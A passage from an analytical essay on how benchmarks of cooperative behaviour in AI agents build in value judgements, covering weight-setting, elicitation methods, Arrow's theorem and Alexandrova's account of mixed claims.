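Labelling strategies as cooperative before the game avoids comparing payoffs afterwards, but the designers have to decide whose benefit makes a strategy cooperative. In the labour scenario, workers can strike together for higher wages or "defect" by continuing to work. Suppose a successful strike gives five workers 10 each, while their boss loses 50 and customers lose 20. If all five strike, every worker has cooperated, even though the total effect is −20. If the workers' gains count twice because they are poorer, the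 total becomes +30. Someone who calls the strike cooperative may have this weighting in mind, but readers can't tell from the label.

Like the strikers, the colluding sellers act together to raise the price of what they sell. Many people would support the strike and condemn the cartel, and they could give good reasons, such as the workers' poverty or weak bargaining position. But these are reasons for valuing some people's gains more than others', so the designers have made the comparison they wanted to avoid.

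Counting cooperators also leaves out the size of the payoffs. If four agents out of five cooperate, the share is 0.8 whether the fifth agent's choice lowers the others' payoffs by 1 or 1,000.

The contest itself seems to have used a different score. According to the paper's appendix, a language model scored each agent's individual results. The organizers treated these scores as measures of cooperation because they had designed the situations so that an agent needed to cooperate to do well. This moves the value judgement into the design of the situations and the instructions for the scoring model.

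Smith and colleagues also checked whether the winners depended on the ranking method. Among the six finalists, the top three came in the same order under Elo, a rating system from chess, and under three voting rules. But in the full field, the top three differed between methods. The eventual winner was fourth under Elo, joint second under one voting rule and eighth under another.

The agreement among the finalists is good evidence that the result didn't depend on how the organizers combined the scenarios. But every ranking method started from a single score for each agent in each run. None of the methods could show whether the winner would change if someone cared more about fairness or outsiders, because the organizers hadn't scored those separately.

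### Who should set the weights

At least six groups could claim the right to set the weights for judging an AI agent's dealings, and each has some reason to choose them badly.

| Who sets the weights | Claim | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Understands the agent, and can use the same weights for every customer | Wants the agent to score well and sell |
| Deploying organization | Is responsible for the agent's deals and pays for many of its mistakes | Puts its own profits first |
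| User | The agent acts on this person's behalf | Wants a larger share, and may overlook rare or delayed costs |
| Counterparty | Lives with the result but didn't choose the agent | Wants the agent to give in easily |
| Outsiders | Can suffer losses without having agreed to anything | Have little reason to value the parties' gains |
| Regulator | Has legal authority and can represent people who are absent | May worry more about visible harm than about lost gains, or listen mostly to lobbyists |

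These groups can disagree about which of the invented agents A, B and C is best. If each party considers only its own payoff, the first prefers A, which gives it 9, and the second prefers C, which gives it 8. The outsiders would accept A or B, since only C harms them.

A firm that is equally likely to be on either side of a deal has less reason to favour one side. Its average payoff is 6 with A, 5 with B and 8 with C, so it would choose C. Taking turns in the two roles removes the bias between the parties but doesn't help the outsiders, who never hold either role.

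No single party has a good claim to set every weight. A hospital group can reasonably decide how much of its own money to spend on avoiding legal fees, just as the supervisors in the bank study could decide what mattered in a teller. The hospital group has a much weaker claim to decide how little a neighbour's loss should count. A regulator could set a minimum weight for outsiders' losses and let the organization set the rest. That seems better than letting either of them set every weight, though one minimum may not suit every kind of harm.

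### Ways of finding out what people value

Whoever has the right to set the weights must still express what they value as numbers. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviews many ways of doing this. One of the simplest is to ask people to divide 100 points among the outcomes. John and Edwards suspect that this makes people think about the differences between weights, although a composite depends on their ratios.

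Points can mislead in the same way as weights in standard units if people don't know how much the outcomes vary. Suppose a manager gives 60 points to the full range of joint surplus and 40 to the full range of outsider welfare. If surplus varies five times as much as outsider welfare across the agents, the manager has given a dollar for an outsider more than three times the weight of a dollar for a party, perhaps while believing that the party's dollar counts for more.

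A better approach is to state the ranges and ask how much surplus the manager would give up to move outsider welfare from its worst level to its best. John and Edwards call a version of this "pricing out". It makes the trade-off clear, but some people find it hard or offensive to put a price on an injury.

Asking people only to rank the outcomes is easier, but an analyst then has to turn the ranks into weights. For four outcomes, one formula in the review gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while another gives 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. John and Edwards found little reason to prefer any particular formula.

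People can also narrow down the weight they give an outsider's loss by choosing between pairs of agents, without naming a number. Someone who judges agents by total payoffs and prefers A to C must give that loss a weight above 0.44. If they also prefer C to B, the weight must be below 0.67.

Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion*, developed a method that infers the weights for many outcomes at once by finding those that best fit a judge's choices. It can also find one set of weights for several judges, but a common set can fit every judge poorly. If one judge's choices require the weight on outsiders to be above 0.9 and another's require it to be below 0.3, no single weight fits both.

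Analysts can also infer weights from past decisions, as Rotundo and Sackett did from the managers' ratings. This shows what people do when they aren't thinking about weights, but analysts have to assume that people's habits reflect their values. If a hospital group never recorded how its purchases affected outsiders, its past choices can't show how much weight it would have given those effects. The method is also unreliable when the outcomes are correlated, because different statistical measures of importance can give conflicting results.

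People's stated values don't always match how they decide. John and Edwards describe a 1972 study in which stockbrokers divided 100 points among eight features of a company and also judged a series of stocks. The brokers' average stated weights correlated only 0.34 with the average weights inferred from their judgements. For business students, the correlation was 0.79. The researchers suggested that experienced brokers made their judgements automatically and had become less aware of their reasons. The brokers' mismatch was unusually large, though, and John and Edwards conclude that stated and inferred weights often agree well.

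All of these methods collect the views people already have. In public deliberation, people first learn about the problem and hear from others, and may change their minds. Tennison (2025), in *The thick and thin of public involvement*, distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects quick reactions, from "thick" involvement, which requires people to think hard about a complicated issue. An online survey in which thousands of people divide 100 points would be thin, while a panel that spends several days with buyers, sellers and neighbours would be much thicker.

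A panel can also question what the tester has decided to measure. Alexandrova and Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define "thriving". They argue that researchers who measure such things for public policy shouldn't settle the definition alone. A similar process for AI agents might show, for example, that small suppliers care more about late payment than about price. But it takes time, and people who can easily attend and who speak confidently may have too much influence.

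### When people still disagree

Discussion may not produce agreement, and voting has problems too. Suppose the two parties and the outsiders each have one vote on A, B and C. The outsiders lose nothing from A or B but prefer B because it causes fewer disputes.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | A | C | B |
| Second party | C | B | A |
| Outsiders | B | A | C |

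B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining agent, the remaining agent always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. His theorem covers every method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. Four conditions seem reasonable:

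- The method gives a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person always gets their way.

No method can meet all four. Majority voting fails the first, as the example shows. Letting the developer decide everything meets the first three but fails the last.

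The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. It doesn't cover adding up everyone's payoffs, because that method uses how much each person gains or loses. But adding payoffs requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which Smith and colleagues hoped to avoid. A group therefore has to make such comparisons or accept a voting method that breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

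Voting works better if people disagree about only one weight. Suppose five people want an outsider's loss to count 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 times as much as a party's, and each prefers weights closer to their own. The median, 0.4, then beats every other weight in a majority vote. The median is also harder to manipulate than the average. If the person who wants 1 asks for 5 instead, the average rises from 0.42 to 1.22, but the median stays at 0.4.

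The result still depends on who takes part. At a weight of 0.4, C beats A by 12.4 to 12. If two more people join and both want a weight of 1, the median rises to 0.5, C's score falls to 11.5, and A wins. Just by choosing whom to invite, an organizer could therefore decide whether the cartel wins. The circles can also return when several weights are in dispute.

### Open value judgements or a range of weights

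In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that a measure can depend on values and still be objective. She uses the term "mixed claim" for a claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. An example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. "This game score predicts cooperative behaviour" is also a mixed claim if the criterion for cooperation includes fairness or the welfare of outsiders.

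Alexandrova proposes three rules for such claims. Researchers should uncover the value judgements in their methods, check whether the claim depends on disputed judgements, and consult the people concerned. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a summary of her book, she says the research gets its legitimacy from making value judgements openly and inclusively, and doesn't need to find the one correct definition.

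She criticizes how psychologists usually check their questionnaires. *Is Well-being a Number?*, another summary from the book, says they mostly compare one questionnaire with similar ones, which turns a philosophical problem into a technical one and hides the values involved. Researchers could make the same mistake by checking one cooperation benchmark against another. A high correlation might mean only that the designers of both left out outsiders.

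The main alternative is for analysts to publish results for a range of weights without recommending any of the weights. The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered some support for this approach in 1961 by separating two kinds of judgement. Someone who *appraises* an agent endorses a standard and judges the agent by it, while someone who *estimates* says only how well the agent meets a given standard. "With a weight of 2 on outsider welfare, the game score has a validity of 0.14" is an estimate, and people can accept it whatever weight they prefer.

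Analysts have no special authority to decide how much a neighbour's sleep is worth, and publishing the range lets readers apply their own values. It also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the most flattering weights.

But the analyst still has to choose the range of weights. In the earlier game-score example, validity is positive at low outsider weights but slightly negative at 5, so an analyst who stops at 2 can say that the test works for every weight shown, which would be false if the range extended to 5. Readers also can't add an outcome that nobody recorded, or correct a classification that counts strikers as cooperative and leaves out their customers.

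The two views can be combined. Publishing a range is a practical way to follow Alexandrova's second rule, since it shows which disagreements affect the conclusion. If nobody consulted wants an outsider weight above 2, they can all agree that a higher game score is a good sign, even if they disagree about how good. Consulting people first would also help the analyst choose a sensible range and find out what the test has missed.

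A range isn't enough for an organization that has to choose between A and C. If it deploys C, the people who bear the loss can reasonably ask who decided their loss should count for so little, and why.
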